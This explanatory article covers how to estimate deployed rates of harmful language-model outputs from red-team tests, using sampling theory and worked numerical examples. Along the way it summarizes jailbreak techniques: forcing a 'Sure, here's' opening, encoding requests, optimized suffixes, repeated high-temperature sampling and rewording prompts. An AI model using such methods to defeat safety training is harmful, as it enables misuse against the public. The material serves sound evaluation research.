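# Estimating how often a deployed AI model produces rare harmful outputs from red-team tests

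## The question, the terms and a running example

A large language model is a computer program that responds to text with text. Before a company releases one to the public, it usually has a red team, made up of people or other programs, search for inputs that make the model fail. The red team's report often includes the attack success rate, which is the percentage of its attempts judged to have produced the harmful output it was looking for, such as instructions for a weapon or a harassing message.

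Developers, customers and regulators also want to know how often the model will fail in ordinary use. This is the deployed rate, the share of real uses of a model, over a stated period and counted in a stated unit, that end in a defined harmful output. It can be thousands of times smaller than the attack success rate, because a red team picks prompts that are likely to cause failures and the public mostly does not. Most people who ask whether a model is safe enough to release want to know the deployed rate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes the purpose of risk evaluations as inferring how a model will behave after deployment, on queries that nobody has yet tried.

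Estimating how often these outputs occur is hard because a deployed model handles far more queries than any test. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* points out that an evaluation might cover thousands of examples, while a deployed model might process billions of queries a day. A jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's safety training) could fail in every one of several thousand test attempts and still work once in a million, or about a thousand times in a billion attempts.

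### What a model does with a prompt

The text a user sends to a model is called the prompt. The model processes it as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. The software then picks one and adds it to the string, and the model computes again. A long answer takes hundreds or thousands of these picks.

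The software usually picks the next word at random, in proportion to the probabilities. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of an unfinished sentence, "Instead of turning left, she turned", which could continue with "right", "around" or "back". If a model gave "back" a probability of 5%, about one run in twenty would end that way. In the same way, a model may refuse a harmful request nearly every time and still give a small probability to an opening word that leads into a harmful answer.

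A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. At temperature zero it always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always give the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test that sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a model whose weights anyone can download. This produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses had the same first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the texts diverged further from there.

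The cause was the load on the server. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds up long lists of numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order gives a slightly different sum, which can change which of two close candidates scores higher. When Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical, but most commercial services don't run that way.

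A single test of a prompt records what the model did on that occasion. The prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that the model produces the harmful output when it answers that prompt once. A single refusal is compatible with many values of this probability.

### What a red team does

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes a typical exercise in which the organizers tell the testers what the model is not supposed to do, and the testers try one prompting strategy after another until the model does it. A tester might ask for the forbidden text outright, then add an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here's", then translate the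 whole request into a computer encoding that the model can read but may not have learned to refuse.

A grader, who may be a person or another model, then decides whether each output counts as harmful. Graders can disagree. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares eight graders from published red-teaming studies on the same 2,080 responses. The graders produced different attack success rates, and in one comparison two of them disagreed about which of two models was more vulnerable. An attack success rate therefore depends partly on the grader, even before anyone uses it to estimate how often the model produces harmful outputs in public use.

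*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) notes that red teaming traditionally produced a qualitative description of a model's weak points and the attacks that reach them. A biased search is right for that purpose, because one working attack proves that a weakness exists, and a tester who spent a week sending typical homework questions would waste it. The bias becomes a problem when testers use the same search to produce a number meant to describe more than the search itself. Chouldechova and colleagues see this use growing.

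### From a sample to a population

In statistics, a population is the whole set of things a claim is about, and a sample is the part of it that somebody has examined. A rate is a count of events divided by a count of opportunities for them, such as failures per conversation. For a claim about a deployed model, the relevant population is the population of use, which is all the conversations or requests the claim covers, including attacks. This population usually includes future use, since people want to know what the model will do next month, so even a full record of last month's conversations would be a stand-in for it.

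Chouldechova and colleagues compare the step from sample to population with a drug trial. Suppose 65% of the patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the old one. These percentages indisputably describe the patients in the trial, but calling the new treatment better means using them to estimate what would happen among patients who were never in it. Similarly, a red team can report that 50 of its 1,000 attempts worked as a description of its test, but saying that the model fails 5% of the time is an inference, which is meaningful only for a specified population.

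Accounts of sampling usually set three conditions for an inference of this kind:

- Random selection: chance decides which members of the population enter the sample, and every member has an inclusion probability (its chance of entering) that is above zero and that the sampler can calculate. With those probabilities in hand, the sampler can work out how far the result is likely to lie from the truth.
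- Adequate size: the sample must be large enough that bad luck alone is unlikely to give a badly wrong answer. For a rare output, that means enough tests that at least one failure would probably turn up if the rate were as high as people fear.
- Representativeness: the sample should resemble the population in whatever affects the result, which for a language model includes the topics, the languages and the intentions of the users. The word has several meanings, and a sample can satisfy one of them and fail another.

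Random selection matters most. Statistics Canada's definition of probability sampling requires every member of the population to have a known, positive probability of being included. Without those probabilities, according to the agency's *Sample design*, drawing conclusions about the population requires the "often false assumption" that the sample is representative. In Suh (2010), *Can you really gauge the sentiments of the total U.S. population*, the Pew Research Center's director of survey research explains that a poll of some 1,100 people can represent nearly 300 million because everyone in the population has a chance of entering the sample and the pollster can calculate that chance.

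*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a slightly different list for AI evaluation: enough tests, test inputs that represent those in deployment, and evidence that the model's good behavior extends beyond the particular test items, so that it has not merely learned to pass them. Kaur doesn't list random selection separately, though it is the most dependable way to get representative inputs. Kaur also shows that a model could pass every test and still fail constantly in deployment, if all its failures occurred in a kind of use that the test prompts hardly covered. Passing every test therefore sets no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment without an assumption about how the test prompts relate to the deployment prompts.

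The number of tests needed to find a rare failure depends on how rare the failure is, and hardly at all on how often the model is used. The condition on size is often misstated as a requirement that the sample be large relative to the population, which no practical test of a service with billions of uses could meet. Macmillan's *Sampling from large populations*, a page from a statistics textbook, explains that population size has essentially no effect on precision once the population is at least 20 times as large as the sample, just as a spoonful of well-stirred soup is as good a guide to a large pot as to a small one. A Gallup poll of 1,015 American adults reached only one adult in every 254,200, and this did not make it less precise. If a model fails once in 100,000 conversations, a random sample of 1,000 will contain no failure about 99 times out of 100, whether the service handles a million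 conversations or a billion. According to the same textbook page, a larger sample can never fix a biased method of choosing it.

### A running example

The running example is a hypothetical service with invented numbers. It handles 10 million conversations a day. A failure is a conversation in which the model produces a defined harmful output. The users fall into three groups. Most make ordinary requests, which almost never lead to a failure. A few ask directly for the harmful output, and the model nearly always refuses. Even fewer deliberately attack the model in the ways a red team would.

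| Group | Conversations a day | Share that fail | Failures a day | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 9,989,000 | 1 in 10 million | about 1 | 1.4% |
| Plain harmful requests | 10,000 | 0.2% | 20 | 28% |
| Deliberate attacks | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 70% |
| All conversations | 10,000,000 | 7.1 per million | about 71 | 100% |

The failures a day are averages, since the actual count would vary from one day to the next. The deployed rate is the total of the failures divided by the total of the conversations:

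(0.9989 + 20 + 50) / 10,000,000 ≈ 0.0000071

That is 7.1 failures per million conversations, or about one in 141,000. In practice nobody would have this table, but inventing one lets us compare estimates with the right answer.

Suppose a red team runs 1,000 attacks on the model and succeeds 50 times, an attack success rate of 5%. Someone who mistakes this for the failure rate in deployment would multiply it by 10 million conversations a day and predict 500,000 daily failures. The true figure is 71, so the prediction is about 7,000 times too high.

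The red team's 5% is correct for deliberate attacks because, in this example, its attacks succeed exactly as often as those of the real attackers. No actual red team could count on that. The error comes from applying the 5% to the other 9,999,000 conversations. Calculating the deployed rate takes six numbers (three group sizes and three failure rates), and the red team has supplied one.

The other five can change without affecting the red team's result. If the number of real attacks doubled to 2,000 a day and ordinary conversations fell by the same number, the service would have about 121 failures a day, a deployed rate of 12.1 per million. If better training halved the failure rate on plain harmful requests, the daily total would fall to about 61. In both cases, a red team repeating its 1,000 attacks should still expect about 50 successes.

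Testing only the ordinary requests would lead to the opposite error. Their failure rate is one in 10 million, so even someone who measured it perfectly would predict one failure a day for the whole service and miss the other 70. Those 70 come from 11,000 conversations, about 0.1% of the traffic. A small mistake about how many people attack a model, or ask it for harmful things, can therefore matter more than a large mistake about everybody else.

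Real models show gaps like this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, warns that results on its difficult and adversarial prompts are not representative of production traffic, meaning the public's actual use. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), for an earlier model, gives figures for both kinds of prompt. On difficult conversations built around cases that existing models had handled poorly, GPT-5.5 broke the rules on harassment about 18% of the time. OpenAI also took conversations broadly representative of recent traffic, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply for each, and labeled the new replies automatically. From these it estimated that 0.056% of conversation turns would potentially violate the harassment policy, a rate about 300 times lower.

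The match with the invented service is loose, because the difficult prompts came from production data, not a red team, and harassment is a far more common failure than the one in the example. The 0.056% also leaves out safeguards outside the model, so OpenAI expects the rate in deployment to be even lower. OpenAI calls the method experimental and reports that its estimates are sometimes significantly biased, but the bias would have to be enormous to account for a factor of 300.

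## Defining the rate to be estimated

Defining the rate means settling four things before counting anything: the unit, which outputs count as harmful, whose use the rate covers, and whether it describes the bare model or the whole product, including filters. OpenAI's 0.056% for GPT-5.5, for example, is a share of conversation turns. If those conversations averaged ten turns and none contained more than one bad reply, the same failures would appear in 0.56% of conversations, and a reader who confused the two rates would be off by a factor of ten.

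### Which outputs count

A definition can be precise but useless, like Chouldechova and colleagues' hypothetical test that counts a response as undesirable whenever it contains the word "hibiscus". Red-team studies can also use definitions that are too vague, by citing a policy without working out what it forbids. Chu and colleagues, for instance, wrote 160 prompts intended to violate the usage policies of large AI companies, and reported that attacks using the political prompts succeeded over 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten political prompts against OpenAI's policy and judged that answering one would clearly break it, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A model could therefore do badly on those prompts while mostly following the policy.

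Severity needs a cut-off too. Annotators for *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) scored each response from 0 to 3 for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and a response counted as harmful if any score was 1 or more. Raising the cut-off to 2 could lower the rate without any change in the model. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* used a much stricter criterion, counting an attack as a success only if it got detailed answers to all ten of the forbidden questions participants were given. A common scale may eventually emerge, since Anthropic has published an early draft of a framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

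The event should also be a harmful reply from the model, rather than a harmful request from the user. Harmful requests are easier to spot, but counting them gives a different answer. Of the 41,944 prompt-response pairs in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), 1,535 (3.7%) were harmful, and labels based on the prompt alone agreed weakly with labels based on the whole exchange.

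### What to count them against

Suppose the service in the running example averages five replies per conversation and has 4 million users a day. Suppose also that each of the day's 71 failed conversations contains one harmful reply, and that 50 users account for all of them, because some attackers succeed more than once. The same day then yields four rates:

| Unit | Units with a failure | All units | Rate |
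|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 71 | 50,000,000 | 1.4 per million |
| Conversation | 71 | 10,000,000 | 7.1 per million |
| User | 50 | 4,000,000 | 12.5 per million |
| Day | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Someone who wanted to reassure the public would quote the top row, and someone who wanted to alarm it would quote the bottom one.

Gaps this large occur in real figures. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week, but only 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. (These signs are in what users write, not in the model's outputs.) It is also easy to change the unit by mistake when repeating a figure. OpenAI reported that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. A news report, heise's *ChatGPT*, gave this as 0.15% of weekly conversations,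 then multiplied it by 800 million weekly users to get 1.2 million conversations. The product is a number of users, each of whom could have had one or many such conversations that week.

Tests that sample several answers per prompt raise the same problem. According to Kaur, the model card (the developer's technical report) for Claude 2, which Anthropic released in 2023, describes a test that sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts. In four cases, the model produced a response that the grader judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Four prompts out of 328 is 1.2%, and Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But users receive individual responses, and the card doesn't report how many of the test's 1,640 responses were harmful.

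If one bad response in five was enough for a prompt to count, the number of harmful responses could have been from 4 to 20, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. According to the card, the attack disrupted about half of the sampled responses in one of the four cases, which narrows the range only slightly. Nobody can calculate the per-response rate from the published numbers, though Anthropic could have made this possible by also publishing the number of harmful responses.

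An expert red teamer who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each in light of the last reply, has in Kaur's view run one trial, because the hundred results depend on each other. A second trial means starting again with a different person or random seed and nothing carried over. Counting each prompt as an independent test would make the evidence look far stronger than it is.

### Whose use, and of which system

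In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) give a complete description of the population for their study of misbehavior in ChatGPT. They drew user turns at random from the conversations of people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, OpenAI's own employees, business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding product Codex, conversations with file attachments, and all traffic from the API, the interface that other companies' software uses to reach the model. For each turn, the grader judged only the model's final reply. The authors therefore describe their rates as most representative of this filtered traffic.

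Some of those exclusions could matter a great deal, because a person planning to misuse a model has an obvious reason to choose a temporary chat or refuse data sharing. The study can't measure how many do. Drawing user turns at random is correct for estimating a rate per reply but wrong for a rate per conversation, because a conversation with 50 user turns is 50 times as likely to supply each draw as a conversation with one.

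The definition should also specify the time period, because a rate measured in March may not hold in June. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given misbehavior often varied more from week to week under one model than it changed when a new model replaced the old one. Updates to the model's instructions during those weeks may explain part of this variation.

Calling a sample "representative" is ambiguous unless the writer names the population it represents. Anthropic's announcement *Claude 2* describes an internal test on a "large representative set of harmful prompts" and calls the model twice as good as its predecessor at giving harmless responses. At best, such a set represents harmful prompts, which make up about 0.1% of conversations in the running example.

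The remaining choice is whether to test the model alone or the product built on it, since one model can have different deployed rates in different products. A commercial product usually wraps the model in other software, such as a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message) and classifiers (separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests or replies). If a filter in the running example stopped 80% of harmful replies, the model would still produce 71 a day, but only about 14 would reach users. The rate would be 7.1 per million for the model and 1.4 per million for the product. A system prompt can also make a visible difference. Anthropic's Transparency Hub reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged other points of view in 41.4% of test cases through the API and in 60.2% on the company's own site, where the system prompt instructs the model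 to be even-handed. These figures measure balance rather than harm, but a system prompt could change a harm rate too.

### Four quantities that people call "the risk"

With those choices made, each prompt x in the population has an elicitation probability p(x), the chance that a single answer to it contains the harmful output. A prompt here includes any earlier turns of the conversation. p(x) depends on the settings as well as the wording. At temperature zero, it would be 0 or 1 if the software always gave the same answer. At higher temperatures, it can be anywhere in between.

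The deployed rate p, counted per response, is the average of p(x) over the population of use, with each prompt weighted by how often people send it. On average, n uses produce np failures.

People often care more about the chance of at least one failure in n uses. If a use fails with probability p, it goes well with probability 1 − p. If the uses are independent, all n go well with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one fails is whatever remains:

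1 − (1 − p)^n

If a company buys access to the service in the running example and its staff use it just as the general public does, then p is 7.1 per million conversations. This rate stays the same however much the staff use the service, but the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of conversations. Over 10,000 conversations it is 1 − 0.9999929^10,000, or about 7%. Over 100,000 it is 51%, and over a million it is 99.9%.

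This chance is easy to confuse with the expected number of failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* confuses the two in a footnote about a model with a one-in-a-million failure rate and a million queries a day. Such a model averages one failure a day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%, because some days have several and others have none. The formula also holds only if queries fail independently. If a working jailbreak spreads online and hundreds of people try it in one afternoon, failures cluster, and the chance of a week with no failures is higher than the formula gives for the same average rate.

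Anthropic's work on forecasting rare behaviors uses two further quantities. The first is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts, which is roughly how well the best available attack works. It tends to grow with n because a larger set is more likely to include a very bad prompt, and Anthropic's researchers try to predict that growth from small tests. The second is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. If the threshold is high, this share includes only prompts that routinely cause the failure.

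These can diverge widely. For example, two hypothetical models each answer the same 1,000 prompts once. Model A has an elicitation probability of 0.1% on every prompt, while Model B has 50% on two prompts and zero on the rest.

| Quantity | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Chance of at least one failure | 63% | 75% |
| Riskiest prompt | 0.1% | 50% |
| Share of prompts above 10% | 0% | 0.2% |

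For a fixed list like this one, the chance of no failure is the product of 1 − p(x) over all the prompts, which for Model B is 0.5 × 0.5. The models produce the same number of failures on average, so a service that tracked only that average could not tell them apart. They are very different to an attacker, because Model B has two prompts that each work half the time, and anyone who finds one can share it.

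### Ten thousand answers to the same request

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* shows how much testing a single answer per prompt can miss. The experiment used 313 plainly harmful requests without jailbreaks, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. Five models with public weights, all trained to refuse such requests, answered each one once with greedy decoding (temperature 0), then 10,000 times at temperature 1. A grading model scored every answer from 0 to 1, and answers at 0.75 or above counted as harmful.

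| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied on greedy answers. With repeated sampling, Llama at first gave harmful answers to fewer of the requests than Qwen did, but the order reversed after about 1,000 answers per request. Which model was safer therefore depended on whether someone asked once or kept asking.

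The right-hand column shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries, so the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is not the share of its answers that were harmful. A request with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in that many tries, and a request at one in 1,000 is almost certain to. The column therefore approximates the share of requests with elicitation probabilities above about one in 10,000, and the average rate could be very low. The columns also differ in temperature as well as number of tries, so repetition may not account for the whole increase. Grading mistakes accumulate over repeated tries too. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would by itself put about 63% of requests in that column. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the real error rate was lower, at least on Olmo's answers.

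Elicitation probabilities also depend on the exact wording of a request. The same researchers had another model reword each request 25 ways, without trying to make it more effective, and estimated each version's probability with a method that needs fewer samples. For Phi-4, a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes had a probability of about one in a million, but the highest probability among its 25 rewordings was 19%. Testing one phrasing of a request is a poor guide to what happens when thousands of people ask in their own words.

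### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate in red teaming as an estimate of a parameter, a fixed but unknown number that describes a population. The parameter is defined only once the red team has specified what counts as success, a probability distribution over attackers' possible goals (such as a phishing site or a bomb recipe), and the conditions of attack, such as the available methods and resources and what the attacker knows about the system. Two red teams that differ on any of these are estimating different parameters, so a gap between their results does not necessarily reflect a difference between models.

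The way a team combines repeated attempts also changes the parameter. If it tries each goal once, it estimates the average of p over goals, where p is now the chance that one attempt succeeds. If it makes k independent attempts at each goal and counts the goal as met when any of them works, it estimates the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose half the goals have p = 0 and the other half have p = 1%. The expected success rate is 0.5% with one attempt per goal and 49% with 392 attempts per goal, since 1 − 0.99^392 is about 0.98.

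Huang and colleagues reported that their method succeeded on 89% of harmful prompts against Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for GCG, an established attack that adds a computer-optimized string of characters to the prompt. Their method left the prompt unchanged, sampled eight answers under each of 49 decoding settings, such as different temperatures, and used a scoring model to pick the worst of the 392 answers. GCG got one answer per prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this evaluation to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

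They then reran the experiment on two sizes of Llama 2, sampling 49 answers to each of 100 prompts under every setting. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate climbed as temperature rose. Raising the temperature lowered the elicitation probability of many prompts and raised that of others from practically zero to slightly above zero. These changes roughly cancel in the average, but even a small probability per answer gives a large probability of at least one success in 49 attempts.

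Simply repeating prompts was a strong attack on Llama 2 7B Chat. Chu and colleagues had tried their 160 prompts once each, unaltered, and reported a 31% success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same prompts 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% of the prompts got at least one answer that the grader counted as a success. The best specialized jailbreak in Chu and colleagues' study had reached 88% with a similar number of attempts, although the graders were not identical.

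Real attackers can also generate 50 responses, so a best-of-50 rate describes something that happens in deployment. But it can't be used as the deployed rate per response. If one of the 50 responses is harmful, it counts as one success in one goal for the best-of-50 rate, but one failure in 50 responses for the deployed rate.

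## What random selection provides

After defining the rate, an evaluator has to choose which conversations to examine. Random selection gives each conversation a known inclusion probability above zero. If a computer randomly draws 100,000 of the running example's 10 million daily conversations, with equal chances, each has an inclusion probability of 1%. The probabilities can also differ between conversations. Scrolling through the logs and opening whatever looks typical isn't random selection, because nobody could work out the chance of opening any given conversation.

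In *Boundaries of Statistical Inference*, the statistician W. Edwards Deming compares careless sampling to judging a container of apples by its top layer. This works if the apples are well mixed, but fails if the grocer has put the best ones on top. Choosing apples with random numbers prevents this bias, however the grocer arranged them. Red teams choose prompts that are likely to produce harmful outputs, so the rate of harmful outputs in their tests tends to be higher than the rate in deployment.

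Sending one attack 10,000 times at temperature 1 gives a random sample of the model's answers to that attack, and so a good estimate of the attack's elicitation probability. It gives no information about how often real users send the attack, so the randomness in a model's answers can't replace random selection of prompts.

### Why the cause of the failures doesn't matter

In the draw of 100,000 conversations, each of the day's 71 failures has a 1% chance of entering the sample. The sample therefore contains 0.71 failures on average, or 7.1 per million, which is the true rate. The evaluator doesn't need to know that most failures come from attackers, because each failure would have the same 1% chance of selection if it came from a long conversation or a request in Welsh.

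The same argument works when inclusion probabilities differ. If conversation i has inclusion probability π_i, the evaluator counts a failure found there as 1/π_i failures. That failure contributes 1/π_i with probability π_i and zero otherwise, so its average contribution is one. The sum of all the contributions is therefore, on average, the number of failures in the population.

The argument for random selection doesn't hold when some failures have an inclusion probability of zero, because those failures can't contribute to the estimate. If all 1,000 attackers used temporary chats and the evaluator could sample only the other conversations, the estimates would average 2.1 per million, no matter how large the sample.

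An estimate is unbiased if its average over repeated samples equals the true value, but the estimate from a single sample can still be far off. About 49% of random samples of 100,000 would contain no failures, giving an estimate of zero. Another 35% would contain one (10 per million), and 12% would contain two (20 per million). Random selection lets the evaluator calculate how large such errors are likely to be.

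### Neyman's objection to hand-picked samples

Statisticians used to accept an alternative called purposive selection, in which the sampler picks units so that the sample matches the population on known characteristics. According to Brewer (2013), a 1925 resolution of the International Statistical Institute accepted both methods. Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, argued that they were not equivalent, based partly on a sample from the Italian census.

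When Italy was about to destroy the original sheets of its 1921 census, the statisticians Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani had to choose a portion to keep. They picked 29 of the country's 214 districts so that the averages of seven characteristics, including the birth rate, would match the national figures. Those averages matched, but the averages of other characteristics often didn't. The spread of values around the averages matched even less well, including for the seven characteristics they had used.

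Matching on the birth rate helps to estimate income only if the sampler knows how the two are related. Gini and Galvani's method assumed a straight-line relationship, but when Neyman plotted average income against the birth rate for the Italian districts, the line was far from straight. Such an error doesn't show up in the sample, and Neyman pointed out that only an extensive inquiry could test the assumption. A purposive sample might still give an excellent answer, but Neyman attributed that to the "uncontrollable intuition of the investigator and good luck".

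A developer who builds a test set to match its traffic on topic, language and length does much the same as Gini and Galvani did. The match is enough if failures depend only on those three things. But an attacker's request for help with a chemistry problem can have the same topic, language and length as a student's.

### What "representative" can mean

Neyman used "representative" to describe sampling methods rather than samples. A representative method lets the statistician give a range for the unknown quantity and know how often such ranges will be wrong, whatever the unknown properties of the population. Neyman named these ranges confidence intervals in the same paper. Random selection meets this definition, unlike purposive selection.

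Many writers use the word more loosely. William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller wrote four papers on its meanings, of which *Representative Sampling, III* (1979) deals with the statistical literature. Students of survey methods still learn several of these meanings, and Study Smart's *Sampling I*, a set of revision notes, lists four:

- A miniature of the population has the important characteristics in their proper proportions. A miniature of the running example with 10,000 conversations would have 9,989 ordinary requests, ten plain harmful ones and one attack. It would usually contain no failures.
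- Coverage of the population, in its loosest form, means including some of every kind. A sample with equal numbers from the three groups would have an average failure rate of 1.7%, about 2,400 times the deployed rate.
- A sample can be good enough for a particular purpose, as a red team's is for finding weaknesses.
- A sample can permit good estimation, meaning that the evaluator can get from it to the population's rate with an error of known likely size.

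Only the last meaning supports a claim about the deployed rate on its own, and Neyman's definition makes that meaning precise. A miniature could also support such a claim if the evaluator had matched it to deployed use on everything that affects failure, but that requires already knowing what causes failures.

### How a small correlation becomes a large error

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of a sample average, whether or not the sample is random. For a failure rate it is:

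sample rate − true rate = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The sampled fraction f is the sample size n divided by the population size N. The standard deviation σ measures how much members of the population differ from each other. For a property that each member either has or lacks, σ equals √(p(1 − p)), where p is the true rate. The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation, across all 10 million conversations, between being in the sample (1 if so, 0 if not) and failing (1 if so, 0 if not). It is positive when failures are more likely than other conversations to be in the sample.

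The formula follows from a few steps of algebra and requires no assumptions about the sampling method. The sample rate is the share of all conversations that are both in the sample and failures, divided by f. Subtracting p from this leaves the covariance of the two columns divided by f. The covariance is the correlation times both standard deviations, which here are √(f(1 − f)) and σ. Dividing this product by f gives the formula.

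Now suppose an evaluator examines exactly the day's 1,000 attack conversations and finds the 50 failures among them. The sample rate is 5% and the true rate is 0.00071%. The sampled fraction is 1,000 out of 10 million, or 0.0001, so the middle term is almost exactly 100. The standard deviation is √0.0000071, or about 0.00266. The correlation must then be about 0.188:

0.188 × 100 × 0.00266 ≈ 0.05

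Here a correlation of 0.19, which would count as weak in many fields, produces an estimate about 7,000 times too high. It is also close to the highest value possible, because scarce 1s limit how large the correlation between yes/no columns can be. Even if all 71 failures had been among the 1,000 conversations, ρ would have been only 0.27.

Random selection keeps ρ very small, though not exactly zero in every sample. Its typical size is 1/√(N − 1), which is about 0.0003 for 10 million conversations, some 600 times smaller than in the attack sample. The typical error of a random sample of 1,000 is therefore 84 per million. That is twelve times the rate being estimated, so even a random sample of this size would be of little use.

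Meng also converts ρ into an effective sample size, the number of independent, equally weighted random draws that would give the same precision. It is roughly f / ((1 − f)ρ²), which is 0.003 for the attack sample, less than a single conversation. One conversation drawn at random would almost certainly contain no failure, and the resulting estimate of zero is far closer to 7.1 per million than the attack sample's 5% is.

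Collecting more data doesn't necessarily help. An evaluator who checked every conversation except the attacks, 9,999,000 in all, would estimate 2.1 per million, which is about as far from the truth as an estimate from a random sample of 280,000 would typically be. The rule that population size hardly affects precision applies only to random samples. If ρ stays fixed, a biased sample's error, relative to the typical error of a random sample of the same size, grows with the square root of the population. Meng estimates that in the 2016 US presidential election, the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it to a large survey was about −0.005. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

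### Large surveys that missed the vaccination rate

Nobody can calculate ρ from the sample alone, because every member has a 1 in the first column. The calculation also needs an outside record of the true figure. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had such a record for US COVID-19 vaccinations in 2021 because it counted the doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) used that count to check three surveys of how many adults had received a first dose.

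| Survey | Responses | People it could invite | Error in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | about 250,000 a week | active Facebook users | 17 percentage points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 every two weeks | households with a known cell phone number or email address (about 81%) | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | about 1,000 a wave | a panel recruited by mail from postal addresses | 4.2 points |

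In April, Delphi–Facebook's effective sample size was below 10. Its margin of error, calculated in the usual way from the number of responses, was too narrow to see on a chart. The official count also had errors, but even if it was off by 5%, Delphi–Facebook's error would still have been between 14 and 20 points.

In both large surveys, the organizers randomly chose whom to invite. But a person's inclusion probability is the chance of being invited multiplied by the chance of responding if invited, and the organizers knew only the chance of being invited. People missing from the list used for selection had no chance of being included.

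Adjusting the results afterward didn't solve the problem. Delphi–Facebook weighted its answers by age and gender but not by education, and people without a four-year degree remained underrepresented by nearly 20 percentage points. Household Pulse weighted by education and race but still overestimated vaccination by more than ten percentage points in late May.

Axios–Ipsos did better because of how it recruited people, including by lending tablets to those without internet access. Small size alone did not make a survey accurate, since two of the three other small or medium-sized online surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked also missed the official rate. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found that in India, the Facebook-based survey was off by an average of 37 points, and a survey about a tenth its size was off by 14.

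### The case for samples that aren't random

Outside researchers usually can't draw a random sample of a company's conversations, because only the company has the logs. Finding rare failures by random sampling also takes many conversations. In the running example, 1,000 random conversations would almost certainly contain no failures, while the 1,000 attacks contained 50 to study.

Zhao (2020) argues in *Sample representation in the social sciences* that researchers should judge any sample by whether it is balanced on the relevant features, however they obtained it. Zhao's reason is that random selection can still produce a lopsided sample by chance, and researchers already check for this and correct it. For example, one large US psychiatric survey gave men's answers more weight because men made up 47.5% of its sample but 49.1% of the population. Rudolph, Zhong and colleagues (2022) take a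 similarly broad view in *What does it mean to be "representative"?* They call a study representative if its estimate generalizes to the target population, whether through the sampling or through later statistical adjustment.

This kind of adjustment works only if the evaluator knows which features affect failure and how common each is in the population, the sample includes every group that matters, and the sampled conversations in each group fail about as often as the rest of that group. The last condition is the hardest to check for red-team data. Suppose an evaluator learns the sizes of the three groups in the running example, measures the first two failure rates correctly, and uses the red team's 5% success rate for attacks. The estimate is 7.1 per million. If real attackers were less skilled and succeeded only 1% of the time, the true rate would be 3.1 per million, and the evaluator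 could not detect the mistake from the red team's data.

Bradley and colleagues argue that anyone who uses an unrepresentative sample should give evidence that whatever distorted the selection is unrelated to the quantity being measured. A red team can't do this when estimating how often a deployed model produces harmful outputs, because it selects prompts for their chance of causing them. It can still use purposive selection to learn how one variable depends on another, which Neyman allowed as an exception. For instance, to find out how an attack's success rate changes with its length, a team does better to choose very short and very long attacks than to use whatever lengths are common.

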